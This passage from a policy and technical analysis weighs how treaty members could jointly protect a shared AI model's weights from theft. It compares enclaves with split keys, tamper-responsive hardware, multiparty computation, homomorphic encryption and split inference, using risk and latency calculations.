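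American policy has also changed quickly compared with the life of a data centre. A rule from January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. This shows that members would depend on American licensing decisions for new chips, whatever voting rights their treaty gave them. It does not show that the United States has ordered a manufacturer to forge an attestation or revoke a certificate for political reasons.

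Other countries have some leverage too. Harack and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of those chips. The Netherlands would be a founding member under Forethought's plan, so it could threaten to cut off future supplies in a dispute. This threat would not help much against a host that already had enough chips to run a stolen model.

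### Software that every member shares

The developers of the agreed program could plant a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. Reproducible builds would not reveal it, because the weakness would be in the source code. Nine separate reviews give the members a better chance of finding it, though reviewers who trust the same software library may all miss the same bug.

Gloria Z notes that companies often use a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, instead of making their builds reproducible. In a joint project, anyone who controlled that service could replace the program for all nine members at once. Settings that the measurement does not cover are also a danger, as the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave system.

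Nine verifiers can also share a single flaw if they all run the same code. A bug that let forged certificates through would then release all nine shares. The members could commission three independently written versions of the verifier and assign each to three members. An attacker who found a flaw in one version would get only three of the six shares needed. If a faulty update crashed one version, the six members running the other two could still release the key.

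Two verifiers would be cheaper but less reliable. If five members used one and four used the other, no single flaw could release six shares, but if either verifier crashed, too few members would be left to start the model.

### Copies from before the encryption

Whoever first encrypts the model can steal it without keeping a copy of the weights or the key, by using a predictable key that they can work out again later. The resulting file would look as random as a properly encrypted one. Joint key generation removes this weakness, but it does not protect against copies made during training.

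There may be many copies of the model outside the enclave. A 90-day training run that saves a one-terabyte checkpoint every hour produces 2,160 checkpoints, and the last few would be nearly as useful as the finished model. Engineers make further copies for testing, and technicians remove failed disks that may still hold copies. One terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Harack and colleagues observe that proving something is absent often requires an exhaustive search, and that smaller devices are easier to hide.

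Encrypting checkpoints inside the training enclaves would prevent most of these copies, but not if a company contributes a finished model. The other members should then assume that the company still has a copy and that its government could obtain one. Splitting the key would keep the model from outsiders and from members who never had a copy, but it would give the group little control over the company until the project had trained a much better model.

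### A quorum that does not use the enclave

Attestation restrains a member only if that member's own release service requires it, so six colluding members, enough for a quorum, can rebuild the key on an ordinary computer. The other three members would see no request and receive no attestation. Threshold decryption does not prevent this, because the six can send their partial results to the same computer.

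Founders who conspire to rebuild the key also need the encrypted model file. If only the United States had copies, the 37 coalitions of at least six founders that exclude it could rebuild the key but would have nothing to decrypt. However, the United States could then deprive everyone else of the model by deleting its copies. Storing copies in several countries protects against this loss but makes collusion easier.

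The members could require each state to keep its share in a tamper-responsive security module that releases the share only to an attested enclave. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists IBM and Private Machines as sellers of devices with the highest US certification for this protection. Each of the six conspirators would then have to break the module in its own possession. That would be a real obstacle, but Petrie and colleagues say it is unclear whether states can defeat the best enclosures. The members would also have to trust the modules' manufacturer.

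### One broken machine in a large fleet

In the simplest arrangement, every server that runs the model has all the readable weights, and an attacker needs to break only one. Suppose that an attacker has a chance p of breaking any given machine in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all m machines stay secure is (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of a leak is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The table shows the result for some illustrative values. Nobody has measured p for a fleet of this kind.

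| Yearly chance per machine | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the yearly risk for 1,000 machines at 1%, the members would have to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

Key splitting tolerates unreliable participants much better. If a thief had a 10% chance each year of stealing each member's share, again independently, the chance of stealing at least six of the nine would be about 0.006%. Each machine in the 63% example is a hundred times less likely to be broken into than a member is to have its share stolen, yet the fleet is far more likely to leak because the thief needs to break into only one machine.

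Real failures are correlated because the machines share firmware, staff and buildings, and this can make the formula too pessimistic. If the whole 0.1% risk came from one flaw that exposed every machine together, the fleet's risk would also be 0.1%, whatever its size. But a shared flaw can also create a risk that the members cannot reduce by using fewer machines. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw common to the whole fleet, on top of the independent 0.1% risk per machine. The total risk is then 65% for 1,000 machines and still 5.9% for ten.

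Neither calculation describes a host state well, because a host state with a working attack can use it on whichever approved machine is easiest to reach, rather than on one picked at random.

The members could divide the model among servers and encrypt each part with its own key. Suppose four groups of 250 servers each held a different quarter of the weights. With independent failures and p at 0.1%, the chance of losing all four quarters in the same year would be about 0.24%, compared with 63% for losing the model if each of the 1,000 servers held the whole model. The extra traffic between servers would slow the model, and a thief with three quarters might retrain the rest. Dividing the model also helps less against the host than against occasional break-ins, because a host with a reliable attack could use it four times.

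### Whether rivals can rely on the same hardware

States have met a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues recount that the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to help secure its arsenal. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the Americans stop Pakistan from using its weapons, and no method available at the time could determine whether it would. A state that depends on another state's enclaves has much the same reason to worry.

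Gloria Z argues in a June 2026 post that most security flaws in commercial enclaves are fixable and that demand for private AI services will pay for much of the work. The main exception is the manufacturers' control of the chips' keys, which has no settled solution. Under a treaty, relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable. The post appeared on the technical governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but it is a fellow's own work and does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

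Gloria Z proposes open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. The members could check an open design, but they would still have to find out whether the factory had followed it. Commercial demand may not help much with that, since, as Gloria Z acknowledges, companies gain little from protecting their products against the most powerful attackers.

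The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would make the members depend on a simpler chip. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-responsive enclosure with an openly auditable secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through that processor, which could encrypt the weights before they left. Petrie and Aarne say this allows robust verification without trusting the AI chip's internal workings. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and disable the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

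FlexHEG would also prevent the manufacturer from updating firmware alone, because the secure processor would accept an update only with signatures from a quorum. The members could require six of nine signatures, as for the model key. This seems the most direct answer to the manufacturer problem, but it is not ready. In 2024 a team was building a demonstration unit for less than $5,000, without trying to meet all the security requirements, and Petrie and colleagues expected development to take several years. One difficulty is cooling, since by their calculation two centimetres of copper around a 700-watt chip would make the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), early versions might still have to compromise on security.

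Harack and colleagues would put the building under joint control. They describe a data centre, in a neutral country or under an international institution, that both sides inspect and guard. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. If someone attacked the site, each side might also have the right to wipe or destroy every device that can store data.

A joint project could keep all its release services inside such a building and connect them to the machines with cables that inspectors had traced. A forged attestation from a laboratory elsewhere could not then reach the release services. But the right to wipe the machines would give each side another veto, and the host state could still try to take the site by force. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.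 The United States would also have to put computing power abroad that it could keep at home under Forethought's plan.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, goes further by avoiding any chip that both sides must trust. Its author thinks rivals are unlikely to trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone the manufacturers' own. Each side would trust only processors made in its own country. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record hashes of the traffic, and the inspecting state could later demand the data behind a random sample of the hashes. Hardware from both sides would check that data in a sealed room and compare results. The author hopes to deploy the system in weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the AI hardware it monitors.

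The draft, however, solves a different problem, in which the state running the data centre already owns the models and is trying to prove that it follows the rules. Random checks can deter that state from breaking the rules if the likely punishment outweighs the gain, since it would have to avoid detection every time. A host that steals a jointly owned model needs to succeed only once, and it may accept being caught afterwards. Random checks could help the members discover forbidden use, but could not replace a system that keeps the weights away from the host.

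### Requiring several manufacturers

Using more than one manufacturer makes forgery harder only if the members require security hardware from two companies to attest to the same server, so that a forger needs attestations from both. If the members accept a server from either Intel or AMD, a host can choose whichever is easier to break. The table assumes, again for illustration, that each company has an independent 1% chance per year of helping with a forgery and a separate 1% chance of withdrawing its service.

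| Rule | Chance that a forgery succeeds | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two companies | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two companies | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three companies | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A two-of-three voting rule looks clearly best. Petrie and colleagues suggest this rule for secure processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and vote on the result. They warn that adding manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the system. The members would also need a procedure for mismatched results, which the low-trust verification draft notes might come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit rather than an attack.

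The advantage largely disappears if the three companies are Intel, AMD and Nvidia, because the US government could pressure all of them at once. To preserve it, no member could have jurisdiction over more than one of the three. The companies might still share a factory, given TSMC's dominance, but a simple security processor does not need the most advanced production methods, so members could have it made elsewhere.

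Requiring several attestations also does not protect the weights from a backdoor in the GPU that has to read them. Network gateways from other manufacturers would limit what such a GPU could send out, but the host could still try to collect the data another way, such as through a hidden radio transmitter. Inspectors would therefore have to check the building as well as the network.

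## What the hybrid gains over enclaves alone and cryptography alone

A GPU can leak the weights only because it has to read them, and two kinds of cryptography remove that need. In multiparty computation, each party holds a share of the data, and the parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's shares. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted data, and the result stays encrypted until someone with the private key decrypts it. The member states could use either method to run a model without its weights ever being readable in one place.

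The key-release design is a hybrid in which cryptography protects the stored weights and hardware protects the running model. The states could instead keep the enclaves but give the whole key to one custodian, as the Future of Life Institute's demonstration did.

### The three designs compared

| Question | Enclaves with one custodian | Hybrid | Cryptography alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the model? | The custodian | Any quorum | Any quorum, which must also help with every calculation or decrypt every answer |
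| What does a thief of the stored file get? | Nothing without the custodian's key | Nothing without a quorum of key shares | Nothing without a quorum of shares |
| What does the host get by breaking one machine? | All the weights | All the weights | One share or an encrypted file, which reveals nothing |
| What does a colluding quorum get? | Nothing extra, since the custodian can act alone | The weights | The weights |
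| What can the manufacturer do? | Forge an attestation and take the weights | The same | Take the weights only by corrupting the machines of a whole quorum |
| What does it cost? | Usually a few per cent of the speed | The same, plus a short delay at each start | Minutes or hours per token for a large model |

Splitting the key mainly protects the members against a custodian who would otherwise hold all of it. Suppose the Netherlands held the whole key to a model running in the United States. To copy the model, the US government would have to break an enclave or forge an attestation, just as it would if nine members held shares. But the Netherlands could decrypt any copy of the encrypted file it obtained, let the United States use the model against the wishes of the other seven founders, or lose the key by accident. A spy could also get the key from one government, instead of having to steal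 shares from six. The hybrid therefore adds collective authorisation to enclaves and removes the single custodian.

Splitting the key does not protect the weights while the model is running, but it adds very little overhead. The members exchange a few kilobytes each time a machine starts, and any further slowdown comes from the enclave, which the single-custodian design also needs.

Cryptography alone protects the weights in use and also gives the members a veto that needs no lease or trusted clock. In multiparty computation, members can stop the model by switching off their own computers if enough of them object.

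Homomorphic encryption would give the members a similar veto, because the host would run the model on encrypted weights and a quorum would jointly decrypt each answer. However, *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that homomorphic encryption keeps data secret but does not guarantee that the server has done the right calculation. A host could submit a piece of the encrypted weights for decryption as if it were an answer. The members would need proof that each result came from the approved model, or a strict limit on how much they decrypted.

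### How states can calculate with weights they cannot read

A neural network mostly multiplies its weights by numbers derived from the input and adds up the results. Suppose one weight is 6 and two states share it by addition modulo 97. State A could hold 33 and State B 70, since 33 + 70 = 103, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 97. Neither state can learn anything about the weight from its own share.

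If both states know that the input is 5, each multiplies its own share by 5 without exchanging any messages with the other. State A gets 68 and State B gets 59, which add up to 30 modulo 97, the correct product.

Usually the input has to stay secret as well. The numbers inside a model depend on its weights, so a state that saw enough of them could begin to work the weights out. Multiplying two shared numbers takes some preparation, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes. Before the input arrives, the states obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. The method relies on the identity

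wx = ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

where w is the weight and x the input. Say that a is 25 and b is 9. The states subtract their shares and exchange the results, so both learn that w − a is 78 and x − b is 93, modulo 97. These numbers reveal nothing because neither state knows a or b. Each state can now calculate its share of the product from the two public numbers and the shares it already holds. With one choice of shares, State A gets 14 and State B gets 16, which again add up to 30.

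The same exchange lets two states multiply matrices with millions of entries in one round of messages. Their GPUs do the arithmetic on shares much as they would on ordinary numbers.

The difficult steps are the nonlinear ones that a network performs between its matrix multiplications. One simple nonlinear step replaces every negative number with zero. Computers that work modulo 97 can use the upper half of the range, 49 to 96, to represent negative numbers. State A cannot tell from its share of 14 whether the total is negative, because that also depends on State B's share. The two states have to compare their shares bit by bit without revealing the bits, and each step of the comparison needs the result of the previous one.

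Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. The usual method first finds the largest score, to keep the numbers manageable. With 128 scores, this takes seven rounds of comparing scores in pairs and keeping the larger of each, and the exponentials and the division come after that. In one protocol that *EncFormer* (2026) analyses, softmax alone takes 18 rounds of messages in every layer.

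Matrix multiplication is the heaviest work in an ordinary model, but under encryption the nonlinear steps are the heaviest, as Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) describe in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*.

Function secret sharing reduces the number of messages. A dealer prepares one-time keys in advance, and each state uses its keys to evaluate its part of a comparison on its own computer. The fastest recent systems work this way, including the one in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026). But the dealer knows the random numbers that hide the data, and could work with either state to remove them and read everything. The states would have to trust a single outsider again or generate the keys jointly, which takes more work.

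### The cost of distance

Every round of messages has to travel between the states. *EncFormer* lists three protocols that need 7, 18 and 30 rounds per layer for the nonlinear steps. A layer also has about six matrix multiplications that must happen one after another, and each adds a round when the states share the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters typically has about 80 layers. With the most economical of the three protocols, one token takes

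(7 + 6) × 80 = 1,040 rounds

A message takes about 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, so the states would spend 73 seconds waiting for each token. A 500-token answer would take ten hours. With the 30-round protocol, each token would take 202 seconds. If both sides can send at the same time, a round takes only the one-way delay, which halves these times. But the published round counts are for short inputs, and longer inputs need more rounds.

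Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Washington is about 10,900 kilometres from Tokyo. A round trip therefore takes at least 109 milliseconds, and the 1,040 rounds take at least 113 seconds, however fast the computers are.

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) measured how the distance between two parties affects the speed of BERT-Base, a language model with only 110 million parameters. The tests kept bandwidth high and constant and varied only the network delay. At 0.02 milliseconds, typical of machines in one building, processing a 128-token text took 1.3 seconds with function secret sharing and 5.2 seconds with a more traditional protocol. At 70 milliseconds, it took 33 and 182 seconds respectively. Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one computer, with an Nvidia A6000 GPU for each, and calculated the network delays from the messages, so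 a real link might be slower.

The states can spread the waiting time across many queries by processing them in batches. In the same study, a batch of 128 raised the number of texts processed per second by a factor of 25 for function secret sharing and 51 for the traditional protocol. Batching would suit a project that analyses a large archive overnight, but it doesn't help a person waiting for an answer or an AI agent that must finish each step before starting the next.

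Adding members also adds work. Most of the fast protocols involve two or three parties, but Forethought's plan has nine founders. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, for small networks on ordinary processors. Some protocols for larger groups multiply Shamir shares directly, which doubles the degree of the polynomial. With a threshold of six, the product would have degree ten and recovering it would take eleven members, so the nine founders could not use those protocols.

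If three of the nine states ran the computation for everyone, any two of those three could recover the weights under the usual three-party schemes. This would lower the threshold from six states to two.

### Measured speeds

The best figures for enclaves on current GPUs come from a June 2026 study by Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company. They ran the same workloads with and without enclave protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests and answers of 2,048 tokens, the protection reduced throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The eight protected GPUs produced about 2,500 tokens per second.

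The performance loss depends heavily on the software and the workload. When the answers were only 256 tokens long, the loss rose to 14%, because the GPUs spent a larger share of their time exchanging encrypted data while they read the prompts. A smaller model on standard software lost 34% to 39%, because the protection made the GPU stop after each token while the CPU collected the result. Patched software removed nearly all of this loss in a test with another model. The members would want to include such patches in the agreed configuration from the start.

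Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers. The performance loss there could be much higher, because the enclave mode blocks the direct path between network cards and GPU memory that large clusters normally use.

No published system has run a model of that size under multiparty computation. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. The largest conventional network that anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record from 2024 that still stood when they finished collecting papers in July 2026. They used the published measurements to project the cost of larger models:

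| Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected time, 70 billion | Projected data sent per token, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties with keys from a dealer | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of one-time keys |
| Three parties | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 21 GB |
| Two parties, partly with homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 18 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | Not given |

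The multiparty times are for fast local networks, so members on different continents would also face the delays calculated above. The first row also leaves out the time to make and deliver the keys. Sending 1.4 terabytes at about 10 gigabits per second would take 20 minutes, and the parties would need new keys for every token.

The network charges alone would be prohibitive. At the Amazon price of $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues use, the traffic and keys in the first row would cost about $29 per token, or more than $14,000 for a 500-token answer.

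The best 2026 result, from Ma and colleagues, is only a modest improvement. On BERT and GPT-style models, their secure inference ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, the system behind the first row. If the larger gain carried over to 70 billion parameters, two minutes would become about 77 seconds. These comparisons are rough, because the systems differ in their security assumptions, models and networks. Das and colleagues could directly compare published results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems. They estimate that private inference at this scale is 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference, so adjusting for those differences would not eliminate the gap.

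### What the fast results protect

Most of this research is about protecting a user's questions from the company that runs the model, whereas joint control requires protecting the weights from the computer that runs it. Protecting the weights often takes more computation.

Cerium, which Jayashankar and colleagues presented in September 2026, is a system for homomorphic encryption on several Nvidia GPUs. It processed a text with BERT-Base in 8.8 seconds and the prompt for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in 43 seconds. These speeds are impressive for homomorphic encryption, but Cerium encrypts only the user's query. The server holds the weights in readable form, so a host state running Cerium could copy the model.

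Encrypting the weights too would remove one of Cerium's main advantages, which is compression. The readable weights of Llama-3-8B would normally fill 112 terabytes in the form that homomorphic encryption requires, but Cerium compresses them about a hundredfold by exploiting patterns in that form. Encrypted weights look random, so they have no such patterns to exploit. The server would also have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes more computation than multiplying encrypted numbers by readable ones.

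The 43 seconds also cover only processing the prompt, not writing the answer. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (October 2026) describes a system that generates whole answers under encryption on H100 GPUs. It needed 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model about a thousandth of the size of today's large models. Much of that time goes on bootstrapping, which refreshes encrypted data so that computation can continue. Bootstrapping alone would take about 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, according to the paper's calculations.

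Multiparty results need the same scrutiny. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, although their method can also work with secret weights. Das and colleagues count 49 systems that protect both the query and the model, but only in the sense of hiding the model from the user. In many two-party systems, the company running the model still has the weights. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages. A state that wants to steal a model might also send false messages, and protocols that resist this are slower.

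### Ordinary software and training

Compared with cryptography alone, the hybrid runs at practical speeds and can use ordinary AI software. An enclave runs the same kind of program as any other server, apart from patches and the code for attestation. Cryptographic methods usually require changes to the model. The kind of homomorphic encryption Cerium uses can only add, multiply and rotate lists of numbers, so programmers must replace nonlinear steps with polynomials that approximate them. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate the original model, 14 modify it more substantially and only seven reproduce it exactly.

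For a frontier project, having to approximate the model could matter almost as much as the delay. Safety tests on the original model would not automatically apply to the approximation, and engineers would have to adapt each new type of model before the members could use it.

The speed gap between encrypted and ordinary computation is wider for training. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits entirely under homomorphic encryption. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 2,967 seconds on a GPU, and the network was 90.35% accurate, against 90.41% for an unencrypted copy. The accuracy shows that the method works, but an ordinary computer can learn this task in seconds, which is why engineers routinely use it as a first exercise.

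For language models, researchers have mostly tried to adapt an existing model rather than train one. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) adjusts a short learned prompt under multiparty computation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With a delay of 80 milliseconds between the parties, it cut the time for one update from 7,287 seconds to 211. At that rate, 100,000 prompt updates would take eight months, and full training changes every weight. Nobody has shown cryptographic training at a scale that would be useful for a joint AI project.

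Enclaves do much better on speed, but the evidence comes from training on a much smaller scale than a frontier run. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s and lost 10% to 13% of the speed. A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, so it depends on network traffic between servers, which they did not test.

### Splitting the model among enclaves

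Some intermediate designs would give the members some of the protection of multiparty computation with less overhead. The simplest is to divide the model's layers between two states and run each half in an enclave. A host that broke its own enclaves would get only half the weights, and the other state could stop the model at any time.

Running the model in two halves is much faster than multiparty computation because the halves exchange only one small message in each direction per token. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 8 to 11 tokens per second with a delay of 80 to 85 milliseconds and messages of 8 kilobytes. In that test, a local computer ran the first and last two layers of a 32-layer model and a cloud server ran the rest. A larger model divided between two continents would need the same number of messages per token, so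 it might answer at about reading speed.

Extra servers and checks can slow this down. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) divided Llama 3.1 8B between a client and two groups of servers connected over the internet. Three servers in each group repeated the same work to catch cheating. The speed fell from about 40 tokens per second on one machine to about 1. Each server could read the layers it ran, so despite the paper's title, this was not multiparty computation in the sense used here.

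A host that has half the weights is also closer to having the whole model. If it has broken its own enclaves, it can record the other half's inputs and outputs and train a replacement on them. Das and colleagues mention recent attacks that recovered weights or inputs from systems relying on splitting and shuffling. Still, replacing half of a frontier model would take far more effort than copying all of it. Dividing the layers between enclaves in different states looks like the most promising addition to the hybrid for members willing to accept slower answers.

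### Multiparty computation among enclaves

The members could go further and run multiparty computation among enclaves from different manufacturers. Three states might each hold a share of the weights inside their own enclave. Researchers have begun to combine enclaves with multiparty computation, as in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), but no published system seems to combine them for a model that several states own.

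If such a system required all three shares, a host that broke its own enclave would learn nothing about the weights. Three colluding states would each have to break their own hardware before they could pool their shares. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that all three succeeded would be 0.1%. Most of the fast systems assume that every party follows the protocol, and attestation would make that assumption more plausible. A backdoor in one state's GPU would reveal only one share, although a manufacturer that supplied all three states could still collect the whole model.

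The hybrid would be at least as slow as ordinary multiparty computation, because the enclaves do not reduce the number of messages. The states could avoid most of the delay by putting all three machines in one building. Huang and colleagues consider this less realistic because it is harder to keep parties in the same place from colluding. In a joint project, the host could also seize all the machines at once, though it would then have to break three kinds of enclave instead of one. The design might suit a small model that the members rarely consult, but it cannot yet run a frontier model at a useful speed.

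### Protecting only a small part

Another option is to run a few important layers under cryptography and the rest on ordinary GPUs. Das and colleagues mention a system called FLUTE that handled a model with 70 billion parameters using partial encryption, but they exclude it from their main comparison because its protection is weaker.

But a small secret part is easier to reconstruct. The host would see the protected layers' inputs and outputs. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) derives how many such pairs are enough to imitate a hidden function. The number grows in proportion to the function's complexity and to 1/ε², where ε is the error the thief will accept. Protecting fewer layers reduces the computation the cryptography requires, but it also reduces the number of pairs a thief needs. At 2,500 tokens per second, a host could collect 216 million pairs a day. *OML*'s result ignores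 the computation needed to fit the imitation, but a host state has plenty of computing power. Martic and colleagues' experiments, in which retraining restored missing parts of a network, also suggest that a small secret part could be reconstructed.

A related group of designs keeps the whole model in a CPU enclave and sends only the heavy multiplications to a GPU that nobody has to trust. This would protect against a backdoor in the GPU, provided the GPU never received the real weights, but most of these systems hide something other than the weights. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the user's data before it reaches the GPU and removes the noise's effect afterwards. It ran nearly twice as fast as a CPU enclave alone on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. But the GPU has the weights in readable form, so the method protects users but not the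 model's owners.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues also discuss two systems that try to hide the weights from the GPU. SOTER multiplies the weights by a secret random number. If one number covers a whole matrix, the GPU can still see the ratios between the weights, which is most of what a thief would want. TwinShield hides some of its calculations by combining scaling with a secret reordering. Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider that combination open to algebraic attack and note that it has no security proof. Neither system could safely replace a protected GPU. Even with a sound version, the host could still obtain the whole model from the CPU enclave.
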